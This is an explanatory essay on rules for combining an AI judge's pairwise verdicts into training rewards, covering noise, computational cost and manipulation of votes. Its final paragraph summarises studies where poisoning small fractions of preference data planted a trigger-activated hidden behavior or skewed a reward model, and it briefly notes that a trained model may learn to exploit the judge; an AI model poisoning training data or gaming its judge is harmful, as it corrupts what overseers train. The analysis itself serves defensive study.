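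*Noisy sorting without resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) studies a judge that compares each pair only once. In large groups, no method can recover the exact order, again because of errors on pairs that are neighbors in the true order. If the judge gets such a pair wrong, swapping the two gives an order that contradicts one fewer verdict than the true order does. Slater's rule can therefore find the true order only if the judge gets every neighboring pair right. At 80% accuracy, its chance of finding the true order is at most 51% for four responses, 21% for eight and 3.5% for sixteen.

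However, Braverman and Mossel prove that the most likely order is almost certain to be close to the true one. For n responses, the total number of places they are displaced grows only in proportion to n, and the largest displacement in proportion to log n. In *Sorting from Noisy Information* (2009), they prove that the most likely order is also close to the truth when the votes are complete orders from the Mallows model. These results are for large groups, so the most likely order of four responses can still put the best response last.

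### Why simple win counts do well

Shah and Wainwright (2015) make the strongest theoretical case for Borda's rule in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*. They call their method Copeland's, but it counts every vote an item wins, so with repeated votes it is Borda's rule. They assume nothing about how error depends on the pair. Each pair has its own probability for which item wins, and these probabilities may even form cycles.

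They prove that win counts identify the top k of n items almost always if the gap in average win rate between the kth item and the next is at least:

8 × √(log n / (n × q × r))

Here r is the number of rounds and q is the chance that a given pair is compared in a given round, so n × q × r is roughly the number of votes that involve each item. If the gap is less than about one fifty-sixth of the threshold, any method has cases where it fails at least one time in seven. No other method can therefore improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor.

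The guarantee defines the true order as the order of average win rates, which is what Borda's rule estimates. If an item is better than another but has a lower average win rate, Borda's rule will get that pair wrong no matter how many votes it has, but its ranking will still be correct by the theorem's definition. This problem doesn't arise in models where one consistent scale determines all the probabilities, such as Bradley–Terry, because ordering items by quality and by average win rate gives the same result.

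The theorem is also limited by group size. Win rates can't differ by more than 1, but the theorem requires a gap of 1.2 for four responses with fifteen votes per pair, and a gap of 1.4 for the eight responses and eight votes per pair in Wang and colleagues' voting runs. It therefore doesn't cover groups of the size that developers use in training, although it may apply to a large stored dataset in which the judge has compared many responses to the same prompt.

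In a simulation with 500 items, Shah and Wainwright added an item that always beat the top quarter and always lost to the rest, which creates many cycles. Win counts still identified the top quarter every time, while Spectral MLE, a method designed for the Bradley–Terry model, did not. They also tested both methods on data from crowd workers who compared distances between cities (16 items, 17% of answers wrong), the pitch of piano keys (10 items, 20% wrong) and the number of spelling mistakes in texts (8 items, 40% wrong). Win counts again found the top quarter more accurately. The experiments did not include Kemeny's rule, Slater's rule or ranked pairs, so they show that counting is robust but not that it is better than removing cycles.

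### The most likely order and the best reward

These results are all about recovering an order, but training needs rewards that are close to the truth on average. *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2014) treats the goal as a separate choice. A developer first decides how bad each kind of mistake would be, then picks the answer with the lowest expected loss.

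Suppose the judge compares each pair in the worked example once, with the same winners as in the majority graph. It is right 80% of the time, its errors are independent, and all 24 orders were equally likely beforehand. Each contradicted verdict then makes an order four times less likely:

| Verdicts contradicted | Number of orders | Probability of each | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 31.0% | 31.0% |
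| 2 | 6 | 7.8% | 46.5% |
| 3 | 10 | 1.9% | 19.4% |
| 4 | 6 | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Slater's order A, B, C, D is four times as likely as any other, but it is still wrong 69% of the time. Response A has a 51% chance of being the best and a 13% chance of being the worst. The verdict "D over A", which Slater's order contradicts, has a 35% chance of being correct.

A reward can reflect this uncertainty by averaging each response's position score over the 24 orders, weighted by their probabilities. A response's position score is the number of responses below it minus the number above it, so the scores in each order are 3, 1, −1 and −3. The averages are about 1.22 for A, 0.89 for B, −0.89 for C and −1.22 for D. They minimize the expected squared error in the position scores.

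The next table shows them as group-relative advantages and compares them with three simpler rewards. The cycle-free graph is the majority graph without "D over A", and its rewards are wins minus losses among the remaining verdicts. The last column gives each row's Euclidean distance from the first row.

| Reward | A | B | C | D | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected position | 1.14 | 0.83 | −0.83 | −1.14 | 0 |
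| Copeland score | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.31 |
| Cycle-free graph | 1.26 | 0.63 | −0.63 | −1.26 | 0.34 |
| Full Slater order | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 | 0.62 |

The raw Copeland scores, computed with the cycles left in, are slightly closer to the expected positions than the cleaned scores are. The full Slater order is much further away because it puts the same gap between A and B as between B and C. But the evidence that B is better than C is stronger than the evidence that A is better than B, since "A over B" is on two of the three cycles and "B over C" is on only one.

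How much cleaning helps depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge is right 90% of the time, the advantages based on expected positions are 1.24, 0.68, −0.68 and −1.24, which almost match those from the cycle-free graph. Slater's order then has a 56% chance of being correct. As accuracy approaches 100%, the expected positions approach Slater's full order, and as it approaches 50%, they become proportional to the raw win counts. A developer who doesn't know the judge's accuracy can't tell which reward is closest. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. So does a simulation by Liu and colleagues, in which most of the verdicts their heuristic overruled were errors.

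Kemeny and Borda give different orders on the full set of ninety votes. At the best-fitting accuracy of 63%, Kemeny's order B, C, D, A has a probability of 52%, followed by C, D, A, B with 30% and A, B, C, D with 10%. The expected position scores are 1.18 for C, 0.71 for B, −0.36 for D and −1.53 for A. Sorting by these scores gives Borda's order, C, B, D, A. C scores higher than B because it is near the top of the two most likely orders, while B is first in one and last in the other. If the judge were right 80% of the time, the same calculation would give Kemeny's order.

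The best rule can be different if only the top response matters. Young notes that Borda's rule sometimes gives a sharper estimate of the best candidate, even though Condorcet's method finds the most likely ranking. Elkind and Shah's *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* describes later work that corrected and extended Young's analysis. The candidate most likely to be best is at the top of a Kemeny order when errors are rare, and is a Borda winner when votes are close to random. In the worked example, C is most likely to be the best response if the judge is right less than about 54% of the time, and otherwise B is.

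Elkind and Shah also consider true preferences that contain cycles, for instance because they depend on several criteria. In that case, they look for the response most likely to beat every other one, which is much easier to calculate because each pair can be treated separately. In the worked example with p = 0.8, C is about three times as likely as B to be that response, although the judge voted for both A and B over C. C's two losses were by 1 and 7 votes, while B's only loss was by 9.

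### What one changed vote can do

A useful rule should not change its result because of one uncertain judgment. In the worked example, A beat C by 8–7. Suppose one of A's votes had gone to C instead, so that C won 8–7, with the other 89 votes unchanged. The last column shows the effect on A's advantage, using evenly spaced rewards for the three rules that return only an order.

| Rule | Before | After | A's advantage |
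|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | A and B tied, then C and D tied | B and C tied, then A and D tied | +1.00 to −1.00 |
| Borda | C, B, D, A | C, B, D, A | −1.34 to −1.39 |
| Slater | A, B, C, D | B, C, D, A | +1.34 to −1.34 |
| Kemeny | B, C, D, A | B, C, D, A | −1.34, unchanged |
| Ranked pairs | C, D, A, B | C, D, A, B | −0.45, unchanged |

Under Slater's rule, A falls from first place to last. The new majority graph has three cycles that all include "A over B", so the rule reverses that verdict instead of "D over A". Copeland's rule only moves one win from A to C, but this reverses the sign of both responses' advantages. Because of one vote in ninety, training would make A less likely instead of more likely.

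Such a change would not be unusual. If the judge picks A over C 8 times out of 15 on average, another fifteen votes on that pair would favor C about 40% of the time.

Margins protect the other three rules because a close verdict has little weight whichever way it goes. A switch from 8–7 to 7–8 changes the margin by 2. For Kemeny's rule, this adds or removes one contradicted vote for each order. Borda's scores for A and C change by 2 each. Ranked pairs processes the verdict last, after larger margins have settled the order. Slater and Copeland use only the direction of the verdict, so they treat one changed vote as a complete reversal.

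The protection applies when a single verdict is close, but not when two whole orders are nearly tied. Under Kemeny's rule, one more vote for A over B would still move B from first place to last. That vote could easily arise by chance. If the judge prefers A to B 80% of the time, A would win at least thirteen of fifteen fresh votes about 40% of the time. Ranked pairs is also sensitive to a single vote, because one more for B over C would give that verdict a margin of 9, the same as "A over B", and the tie-break would then decide whether B comes first or last.

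Rules that return scores can respond more gradually. The extra vote for A over B lowers B's Borda score from 1 to −1. At an accuracy of 63%, it lowers B's expected position score from 0.71 to −0.53, whereas B's position score in Kemeny's order falls from 3 to −3. Dividing by the group's standard deviation stretches small differences between scores, which partly undoes this advantage for Borda.

### More votes or more pairs

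A developer with a fixed number of judge calls can ask about every pair once or about fewer pairs several times. If the responses lie on one consistent scale, covering more pairs is usually better, because each comparison also provides indirect evidence about other pairs.

With sixteen responses, 120 votes are enough to compare each of the 120 pairs once. Another option is to arrange the responses in a ring and compare only neighbors, as the developers of *Nemotron 3 Nano* did, with an average of 7.5 votes per neighboring pair. If each vote measures a difference in scores with the same amount of random error, and HodgeRank fits the scores, both designs estimate the difference between neighbors equally well. For responses on opposite sides of the ring, the variance of the estimate is more than four times as large with the ring, because errors add up along the eight steps between them. *Rank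 Centrality* (2012), which ranks items with an iterative algorithm, likewise finds that accuracy depends heavily on the pattern of comparisons.

The choice of rule also changes when many pairs are missing. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2025) gives each item a rating and adjusts the ratings to minimize a smoothed count of the votes they contradict. This approximates Kemeny's rule but also produces scores. In a simulated tournament with noisy results, the method came closer to the true order than the other methods tested when at least 59% of the data was missing. The ring leaves out 104 of the 120 pairs, or 87%.

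Repeated votes are more useful for close pairs, where indirect evidence is weak. Under Condorcet's model, there is no indirect evidence about neighbors in the true order, so only more votes on the same pair can help. If each vote is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. If each vote on a close pair is right only 60% of the time, it takes fifteen votes to reach 79%. If the judge consistently prefers the wrong response, more votes only make the mistake look more certain, but comparisons with other responses might contradict it.

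Repeating every comparison equally often uses more comparisons than necessary. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) describes how a standard algorithm for sorting n items can tolerate errors by repeating each comparison a number of times proportional to log n. The total is then proportional to n log² n, while the minimum possible is proportional to n log n. The minimum follows from how much information each verdict carries, which is 1 bit if the judge is always right and 0.28 bits if it is right 80% of the time. Identifying the order of sixteen responses takes about 44 bits, or at least 159 verdicts at 80% accuracy. A single vote on each of the 120 pairs therefore can't reliably determine the full order, whichever rule the developer applies.

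These figures support asking about every pair once when the group is small, then using any remaining calls on the pairs that could change the result. In the worked example, more votes on D against A would hardly matter under Kemeny's rule, because the judge has already chosen D fourteen times. But more votes on A against B would help decide whether B belongs at the top or the bottom.

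## How much does each rule cost to compute?

Once the judge has given its verdicts, a computer can apply any of the five rules to eight or sixteen responses in less than a second. This includes Kemeny's and Slater's rules, which have a reputation for being too slow because both are provably hard to compute in general. The proofs concern how the work grows as the number of responses increases, and training groups are too small for that growth to matter. Producing the judge's verdicts takes far more computation than ranking the responses.

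### What the hardness results mean

Copeland's and Borda's rules need one pass over the pairwise results. A group of n responses has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the group roughly quadruples the work. The ranked pairs rule must also sort the pairs by margin and check each verdict against those already accepted. This is still quick for hundreds of responses.

Slater's and Kemeny's rules are NP-hard to compute. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists, but nobody has settled the question, which is known as P versus NP.

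John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that computing a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard. *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web* (Dwork, Kumar and colleagues, 2001) showed that it is NP-hard even with four voters, but left the case of three open. *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) settled that case 25 years later. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the proof in about four hours, starting from an earlier proof for five voters. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi, 2026) proved the same result independently. With one or two voters the problem is easy, because each voter's own ranking is a Kemeny ranking.

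The number of voters matters in these results because each voter submits a consistent ranking, which limits the majority graphs that a few voters can produce. An AI judge that compares pairs need not be consistent, so a single vote per pair can produce any tournament. Kemeny's rule is then the same as Slater's, which is also hard to compute. Peters recounts that researchers asked in 1992 whether Slater's rule was hard, and that Noga Alon proved it was 14 years later. Vincent Conitzer soon found a more direct proof, and Pierre Charbit, Stéphan Thomassé and Anders Yeo found another.

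Such proofs translate a problem already known to be hard into a ranking problem. Peters uses the problem of splitting a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Each point becomes a block of six candidates whose majority graph has exactly two best orders, one for each group. Each link becomes two more candidates, which add fewer disagreements to the ranking if the link's ends are in different groups, so the best ranking gives a split with the most links between groups.

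The proof keeps the blocks intact by replacing each candidate in them with a huge number of copies, so a network of ten points becomes a ranking problem with about 880 million candidates. Smaller hard cases may well exist, but the theorem gives no reason to expect trouble with a group of eight.

Ranked pairs is a special case because its computing time depends on how the program treats equal margins. Brill and Fischer, in *The Price of Neutrality for the Ranked Pairs Method*, note that two versions of the rule are in use. One breaks ties in a fixed order and is quick to compute. Tideman's original version counts a candidate as a winner if any way of breaking the ties would put it first, and Brill and Fischer prove that finding all such winners is NP-complete. With one vote per pair and eight responses, all 28 margins are equal, so a program could process the verdicts in about 3 × 10^29 different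 orders.

The quick version isn't neutral, because it favors some responses over others for reasons unrelated to the votes. In training, a developer can avoid most of this problem by choosing a new random sequence for each prompt, which takes almost no computation and favors no response on average. The hard version is necessary only for finding the complete list of possible winners, which group-relative training doesn't require.

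### How good the shortcuts are

For large problems, theorists have looked for fast methods that come close to the best order. Nir Ailon, Moses Charikar and Alantha Newman proposed one that works like quicksort, a common sorting algorithm. It picks a response at random, puts the responses that beat it above and those that lose to it below, then repeats this within each part. On average, its order contradicts at most three times as many majority verdicts as Slater's order does.

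In the worked example, the first pick determines the result:

- A gives D, A, B, C, which overrules two verdicts
- B or C gives A, B, C, D, which overrules one
- D gives B, C, D, A, which overrules two

The average is 1.5, and the minimum is 1. The method overrules a verdict between two responses only if they form a three-way cycle with the response it picked, so it makes no mistakes when the judge is consistent.

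Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy later proved that a program can get within any chosen percentage of the minimum, such as 1%, in time that grows only as a power of the number of responses. Their method is important in theory but too slow to be useful. Don Coppersmith, Lisa Fleischer and Atri Rudra showed that simply sorting responses by their number of wins contradicts at most five times as many verdicts as necessary.

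The heuristic of Eades, Lin and Smyth is also fast, but it has a weaker guarantee. If every pair has a winner, its order contradicts at most m/2 − n/6 verdicts, where m is the number of verdicts and n the number of responses. For eight responses, the limit is 12 of the 28 verdicts, while a random order would contradict 14 on average. The heuristic usually does much better than this limit, but in the worked example it finds Slater's order only if it breaks the first tie in A's favor.

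The next table shows how the tie-breaks affect A's advantage if the reward is wins minus losses among the remaining verdicts, as in Liu and colleagues' method.

| Picks | Order | Verdicts overruled | A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | A, B, C, D | D over A | +1.26 |
| B, then A | B, A, C, D | A over B, D over A | +0.63 |
| B, then D | B, D, A, C | A over B, C over D | 0 |
| B, then C | B, C, D, A | A over B, A over C | −0.82 |

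Depending on the tie-break, training makes A much more likely, slightly more likely or less likely, or leaves its probability unchanged. The last order is Kemeny's, but the program reaches it only by chance.

A developer can avoid these errors by searching for the best order instead of approximating it. *Taming the Judge* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes using this search for groups of up to ten responses and the heuristic only for larger ones.

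### An exact search for small groups

Eight responses have 40,320 possible orders, so a program can check them all. Sixteen have about 21 trillion, which is too many, but most of that work would be repetition. If the same seven responses fill the top seven places, their best order doesn't depend on how the rest are arranged. The program can work out that order once and reuse it, a technique called dynamic programming.

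Let S be any set of responses, and let cost(S) be the smallest total margin that an order of S alone must overrule. One response x has to come last in S. Putting it there overrules all its wins against the others in S, which gives:

cost(S) = minimum over x in S of [cost(S without x) + sum of x's winning margins over the rest of S]

The program starts with single responses, which cost nothing, and works up to the full group. In the worked example, every set of two also costs nothing, because the loser can go last. The sets of three cost:

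- A, B, C: 0, in that order
- B, C, D: 0, in that order
- A, C, D: 1, in the order C, D, A
- A, B, D: 3, in the order D, A, B

For all four responses, the program compares the four choices for last place:

| Last | Cost of the other three | Margins of its wins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 9 + 1 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 7 + 3 | 11 |
| C | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| D | 0 | 13 | 13 |

The minimum is 10, reached by Kemeny's order, which ranks B, C, D above A. The same program finds Slater's order when every margin is set to 1. Several orders can share the minimum, so the program should pick one at random or keep them all.

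The number of steps grows exponentially, but from a low starting point:

| Responses | Possible orders | Sets | Choices for last place | Margins to add up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40,320 | 256 | 1,024 | 3,584 |
| 16 | 2.1 × 10^13 | 65,536 | 524,288 | 3.9 million |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10^18 | 1,048,576 | 10.5 million | 99.6 million |

These counts are for the worst case, in which all the responses share a cycle. If only five of sixteen responses share a cycle, the program can sort the other eleven and search just the five.

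A similar calculation gives the expected positions from the discussion of noise, which are averages over all possible orders. The program multiplies probabilities instead of adding margins, and sums over the choices for last place instead of taking the minimum. It also needs a second pass in the other direction, which roughly doubles the computation. This is still practical for a developer who prefers to use expected positions as rewards rather than a single best order.

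### Why the judge costs more

An AI judge needs much more computation than the aggregation rules. Liu and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters and needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, that it reads or writes. One token therefore takes about 64 billion operations, several hundred times as many as the exact search for twenty responses. For each verdict, the judge must read two complete responses and often write out its reasoning as well.

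The number of verdicts also grows quickly with the number of responses. Comparing every pair once takes 28 calls for eight responses and 120 for sixteen. Asking eight times per pair, as Wang and colleagues did in their voting runs, raises these numbers to 224 and 960. A training step with 128 prompts and sixteen responses per prompt, the size used for *Nemotron 3 Nano*, would need 15,360 calls even with one vote per pair. Presenting each pair in both orders doubles every figure.

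To save money, developers should therefore reduce the number of comparisons and not worry about the rule. In one version of their method, Wang and colleagues compare each response only with a few fixed reference responses. Comparing 16 responses with four references takes 64 calls.

Ranking m responses by comparing them with one another takes about m log m calls to the judge if a sorting algorithm chooses the pairs, whereas comparing every pair takes m(m − 1)/2. Merge sort, a common method, needs at most 17 comparisons for eight responses and 49 for sixteen. It saves calls by assuming that the judge is consistent, so if A beats B and B beats C, it doesn't compare A with C.

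Sorting therefore hides cycles instead of resolving them. Merge sort orders small groups first and then merges them. Suppose it starts with the pairs A–B and C–D in the worked example. A beats B, C beats D, A beats C and B beats C, so it returns A, B, C, D after four comparisons. If it starts with A–D and B–C instead, it returns B, C, D, A, also after four. The first run never compares D with A, and the second never compares A with B. Whether A comes first or last depends on the order in which the program happens to list the responses, and the developer sees no sign of a contradiction either way.

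### When the ranking itself is slow

Exact search becomes a problem when a developer wants to rank many items at once, such as hundreds of stored responses to one prompt or hundreds of models on a leaderboard. Thirty items have more than a billion subsets, and each additional item doubles the number. Copeland, Borda and ranked pairs with a fixed tie-break are still quick with hundreds of items.

Integer programming is the usual exact alternative for Kemeny's and Slater's rules. The developer represents the order with one yes-or-no variable per pair of items and adds constraints that exclude every three-way cycle. For 200 items, this requires 19,900 variables and about 2.6 million constraints. General-purpose software then searches for the best order under the chosen rule, and it can finish quickly or run for a very long time.

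How long Kemeny's rule takes to compute depends on how much the votes agree. Ali and Meila compared 104 algorithms and combinations of algorithms for the rule and found that problems fall into three types, with strong, weak or no consensus. They recommend different methods for each type and offer a quick test to identify a dataset's type.

Madarasi gives an exact threshold for voters who each give a consistent ranking. If more than two thirds of them support the majority on every pair, the majority graph has no cycle and ordinary sorting finds Kemeny's order. If the required support is two thirds or less, the problem is NP-hard for any fixed number of voters from three up. With fifteen voters, sorting is therefore enough when every majority has at least 11 votes. This guarantee doesn't hold for a judge that only compares pairs, because its verdicts can form a cycle even when each is supported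 14–1.

A developer who uses a shortcut on hundreds of items also has trouble telling how good the result is. Madarasi proves that checking whether a given order is the best one is hard in general. Finding cycles gives a partial check. Any order must overrule at least one verdict in each cycle, so if a program finds 40 cycles and no two share a verdict, every order must overrule at least 40 verdicts. If the shortcut's order overrules 43, it is at most three verdicts above the minimum.

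### What changed in October 2026

Proving that a problem is NP-hard doesn't establish how slow the best possible method must be, so researchers often assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis to get more precise limits. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The hypothesis is that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables.

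In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the exponential time hypothesis is false, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed with another. Lower bounds on running time for ranking problems that relied on the hypothesis therefore no longer have support. They may still be true, because the failure of an assumption doesn't make its consequences false, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Kemeny's and Slater's rules are still NP-hard, because the proofs of their hardness didn't rely on the hypothesis.

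The new algorithm doesn't make exact ranking faster either. Fortnow notes that it doesn't improve on existing methods for problems such as the traveling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT requires too many variables. The obvious translation of a ranking problem has the same drawback, since it needs at least one variable per pair of responses. That is 120 variables for sixteen responses, and the number grows with the square of the group size. The search over sets remains faster because its running time is exponential only in the group size.

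The algorithm also will not help with 3-SAT in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that it only tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

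## How easily can each rule be manipulated?

All five rules can be manipulated. In the worked example, someone who knows all ninety votes and can change four of them can put any response first under every rule except Copeland's. Under Copeland's rule, changing two votes is enough to make any response at least tie for first.

People can misreport their preferences to steer the reward, and outsiders can tamper with some of the votes. The model being trained may also learn to write responses that exploit the judge's weaknesses, without anyone intending it.

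### Lying about one's preferences

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that under almost every voting rule, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard statement of this result. If a rule always picks one winner without using chance, and can elect any of three or more candidates, then either the same voter's first choice always wins or some voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting.

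Three voters are enough to see this for all five rules:

- first voter: X, Y, Z
- second voter: Y, Z, X
- third voter: Z, X, Y

The three responses tie, so a tie-break has to pick the winner. Suppose it picks X, which the second voter likes least. If this voter reports Z, Y, X instead, Z beats both rivals 2–1, so every Condorcet-consistent rule picks Z, which the voter truly prefers to X. Borda's rule also picks Z, with four points to X's three and Y's two. If the tie-break had picked Y or Z, one of the other voters could have gained in the same way.

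A voter can also help their favorite in a less obvious way, by lying about the two responses they like least. In the worked example, suppose that fifteen people each voted once on every pair, and that one of them honestly ranks the responses C, D, B, A. Kemeny's order is B, C, D, A. If this person reports C, D, A, B, A's win over B grows from 12–3 to 13–2, and Kemeny's order becomes C, D, A, B, which moves their favorite from second place to first.

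Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, suggested that even where manipulation is possible, it might be too hard to compute. They described a rule whose winner is easy to compute but under which finding a lie that helps the voter is NP-complete, even if the voter knows everyone else's preferences. Many standard rules lack this protection, but Xia, Zuckerman and colleagues proved in 2009 that ranked pairs has it, even when only one voter lies. Parkes and Xia, in *A Complexity-of-Strategic-Behavior Comparison between Schulze’s Rule and Ranked Pairs*, extended this result to bribing voters and to adding or deleting candidates. Schulze's rule is weaker in this respect, because a fast algorithm can find a ballot that lets a single voter make a chosen candidate win, if one exists.

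This hardness gives no protection with eight candidates. A voter can submit only 40,320 different orders, and a program can try them all in seconds. If voters compare pairs and can be inconsistent, there are 2^28 possible sets of answers, about 268 million, which is still manageable for an ordinary computer. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues use the same kind of search in a benchmark that tests whether language models acting as voters can find dishonest ballots that get them a better result. For each of 600 small elections, a program tries every possible ballot and records which ones would improve the voter's result.

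*Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control* (2012) confirms that the difficulty comes mainly from the number of candidates. But when votes have different weights, a group of liars can face an NP-complete problem under ranked pairs with only five candidates. Parkes and Xia also acknowledge that NP-hardness describes only the worst case. In most large elections, a group of liars can tell from its size alone whether it can succeed.

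Annotators rarely know the other votes, which is probably a better defense because the search requires that knowledge. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues describe an experiment by Wesley Holliday, Alexander Kristoffersen and Eric Pacuit in which more than 100,000 small neural networks learned to manipulate elections with three to six candidates, often from limited information. Borda's rule was among the easier rules to manipulate, while instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, was among the harder.

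### Feedback that gives less reason to lie

An AI judge usually has no stake in the result, so the theory of strategic voting matters most when the votes come from people. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that standard reward-model training can act like Borda's rule when annotators disagree for reasons the data don't record. Annotators who understand this can gain by misreporting their preferences.

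Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* how an annotator can manipulate a method that picks the response with the highest total value. Suppose one annotator cares only about accuracy and another only about brevity. Response X scores 1/2 on both, while Y scores 3/4 on accuracy and 0 on brevity. X has the higher total, 1 against 3/4, so the method picks X. But if the first annotator pretends to dislike brevity as much as they like accuracy, the reported totals become 1/2 for X and 3/4 for Y. The method then picks Y, which the first annotator prefers but which is worth nothing to the second. In the worst case, a single annotator who lies can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad.

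A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable total value, or one fifteenth with fifteen annotators. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method can do little other than follow one annotator or choose between two fixed options.

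Their own method achieves better results by allowing a small incentive to lie. It estimates how much each annotator values each feature of a response, takes the median across annotators, and accounts for estimation errors by optimizing for the worst plausible case. An extreme report moves the median no further than a mild one on the same side, so exaggerating achieves little. The possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per annotator.

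The guarantee assumes that each annotator's preferences are a weighted sum of known features and that the model can adjust every feature independently. These are strong assumptions, and the second is doubtful for pairs such as length and completeness. The method also loses accuracy even when everyone is honest. If three annotators give a feature weights of 0, 0 and 9, the average is 3 but the median is 0, so the one annotator who cares about the feature has no influence. This error shrinks as the number of annotators grows, but the bound on the estimation error grows in proportion to that number. With four times as many annotators, each would need to make sixteen times as many comparisons to keep the bound the same.

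The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two options. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses this by treating the trained model's behavior as a long list of choices between two options and letting people vote on each one separately. A false vote can then only push that choice away from what the voter wants. Standard training has the same property if annotators always choose the response they prefer and the training questions match those the model will face. In practice, people who care little about a question answer it inconsistently, which reduces their influence, so they can gain by pretending to be certain.

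Voters have no reason to lie about a pair when a majority vote on that pair alone decides it. Aggregation rules lose this protection when they resolve cycles, because they overrule the majority on some pairs based on votes on other pairs. A false vote on one pair can then change the result of another.

Strategyproof voting can also lose value because it ignores how strongly people feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this loss has no upper limit when a few people care a great deal and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. They also tested a method that in effect follows a randomly chosen person on each question. Such extreme disagreements did not arise in their four datasets, including one with 2,387 people who compared chatbot responses, so the method lost only a limited part of the achievable value.

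Removing suspicious annotators is simpler, but it can change the result as much as manipulation would. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that for 18.6% of prompts, excluding the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful.

### Changing a few votes

An outsider with access to the votes can change them directly. The next table shows how many of the ninety votes in the worked example they would have to change to put each response alone in first place.

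| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | 7 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Borda | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Slater | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Kemeny | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Ranked pairs | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The cheapest ways to promote D show how the rules differ:

- **Slater:** Two votes turn B's 9–6 win over D into a 7–8 loss. "C over D" is then the only verdict on every cycle, so the rule overrules it and returns D, A, B, C.
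- **Borda:** Two votes moved from C to D raise D's score from −1 to 3 and lower C's from 3 to −1. B stays at 1.
- **Kemeny:** Three votes moved from C to D cut the margin of "C over D" from 11 to 5. The order D, A, B, C then overrules a total margin of 8, less than the 10 for B, C, D, A.
- **Ranked pairs:** The same three votes put "C over D" below "B over C" in the list. By the time the rule reaches it, D is already above C through A and B.
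- **Copeland:** D has to beat all three rivals, which takes two votes against B and six against C. Two wins aren't enough, because the four responses share six wins and at least one rival would also have two.

Copeland's rule is much easier to manipulate than it looks. After the two votes against B, D already ties with A for first place, and D's group-relative advantage has risen from −1 to +1. The other six votes raise it only to +1.34.

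Slater's rule needs fewer changes than Kemeny's to promote D but more to promote C, so these numbers can't be used to rank the rules in general. They also apply only to an attacker who can see every vote and choose which ones to change.

A manipulator can sometimes promote a response by adding votes that compare only other responses. For example, one more vote for A over B can put C first under Kemeny's rule, and one more vote for C over A can put B first under Slater's. A developer who checks only the votes on the winning response would miss both changes.

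Döring and Peters (2024), in *Margin of Victory for Weighted Tournament Solutions*, study how many votes must change to remove a winner. With eight responses and fifteen votes per pair, removing the most secure possible Borda winner takes 46 changes. The figure is 18 for Split Cycle, a rule that deletes the weakest verdict in every cycle and picks the responses that remain unbeaten. Ranked pairs always picks one of Split Cycle's winners, so removing its winner also takes at most 18 changes.

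In Döring and Peters's simulations with 30 candidates and 51 votes per pair, changing two to five of the 22,185 votes was enough, on average, to unseat even the most secure Split Cycle winner. Ranked pairs can do no better on the same votes. The simulated candidates differed little or not at all in quality, so a clearly superior response would be safer. But as the number of candidates grew, winners became less secure under Split Cycle and more secure under Borda. Borda adds up all of a response's results, so one changed vote has little effect on the total. Ranked pairs doesn't add margins together, which protects it against copies but can leave the result dependent on a few votes. Döring and Peters didn't test Kemeny's or Slater's rule.

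Attacks on stored preference data can also succeed with few changes. *SAFER* (2025) cites one experiment in which poisoning 0.5% of the data gave a model a hidden behavior that a trigger could activate, and another in which flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough to manipulate a reward model. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds comparisons must add a number proportional to the size of the dataset. These results are compatible, because a small fixed percentage of a dataset is proportional to its size.

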